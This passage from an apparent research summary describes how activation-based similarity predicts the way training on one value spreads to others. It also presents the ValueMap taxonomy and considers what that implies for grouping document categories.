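Liu and colleagues then compared ways of predicting this spread without training the model. Using a language tool to measure the similarity of the values' written descriptions was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.05 between the predictions and the actual spread. The best methods, which reached 0.45, compare a model's internal activations when a reply upholds a value with those when a reply opposes it. They treat two values as similar if these differences point the same way. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while the spread from the first value to the second can differ from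 the spread from the second to the first.

Part of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour instead of descriptions. The same language tool made substantially better predictions when the researchers gave it replies that uphold or oppose each value, though the best activation-based methods still did better. The activation patterns were much more consistent across models than Paulo and colleagues' influence scores. Similarities between values in one trained model correlated with those in another at 0.84 on average.

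The researchers used these patterns to build a taxonomy called ValueMap. They measured the activation pattern for each of 266 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and an algorithm sorted the patterns into four groups. They named the groups attunement (supporting people's relationships and emotional growth), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity (honesty and professional norms).

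ValueMap's groups come from activations, so training results provide a separate test of them. Liu and colleagues checked whether values in the same group had more similar effects when models were trained on them than values grouped at random. ValueMap scored 2.61 standard deviations above chance. An older taxonomy based on written descriptions scored 0.95, and one in which a language model assigned values to 16 categories from theories of human values scored 1.62. ValueMap's advantage held on average across models and training methods, although the 16-category taxonomy did almost as well in one of the eight combinations.

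For document labels, this suggests that the similarity of two categories' names or definitions is weak evidence for whether to merge them. "Deceives its operators" and "resists shutdown", for example, may sound like separate behaviours but change a model in the same way. The result is not a fair test of human annotators, though, because the language tool had only a short description of each value, while an annotator reads a whole document and sees what the AI in it does.

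Researchers could run a similar study of AI depictions by measuring how a base model's activations differ between documents in a category and neutral documents on the same subject, then looking for categories with similar differences. To check the predictions, they would train models on some pairs of categories that look alike and some that don't. At a correlation of 0.45, many individual predictions would be wrong, so a team could use the predictions to decide which pairs to train on first, but not as a substitute for training.
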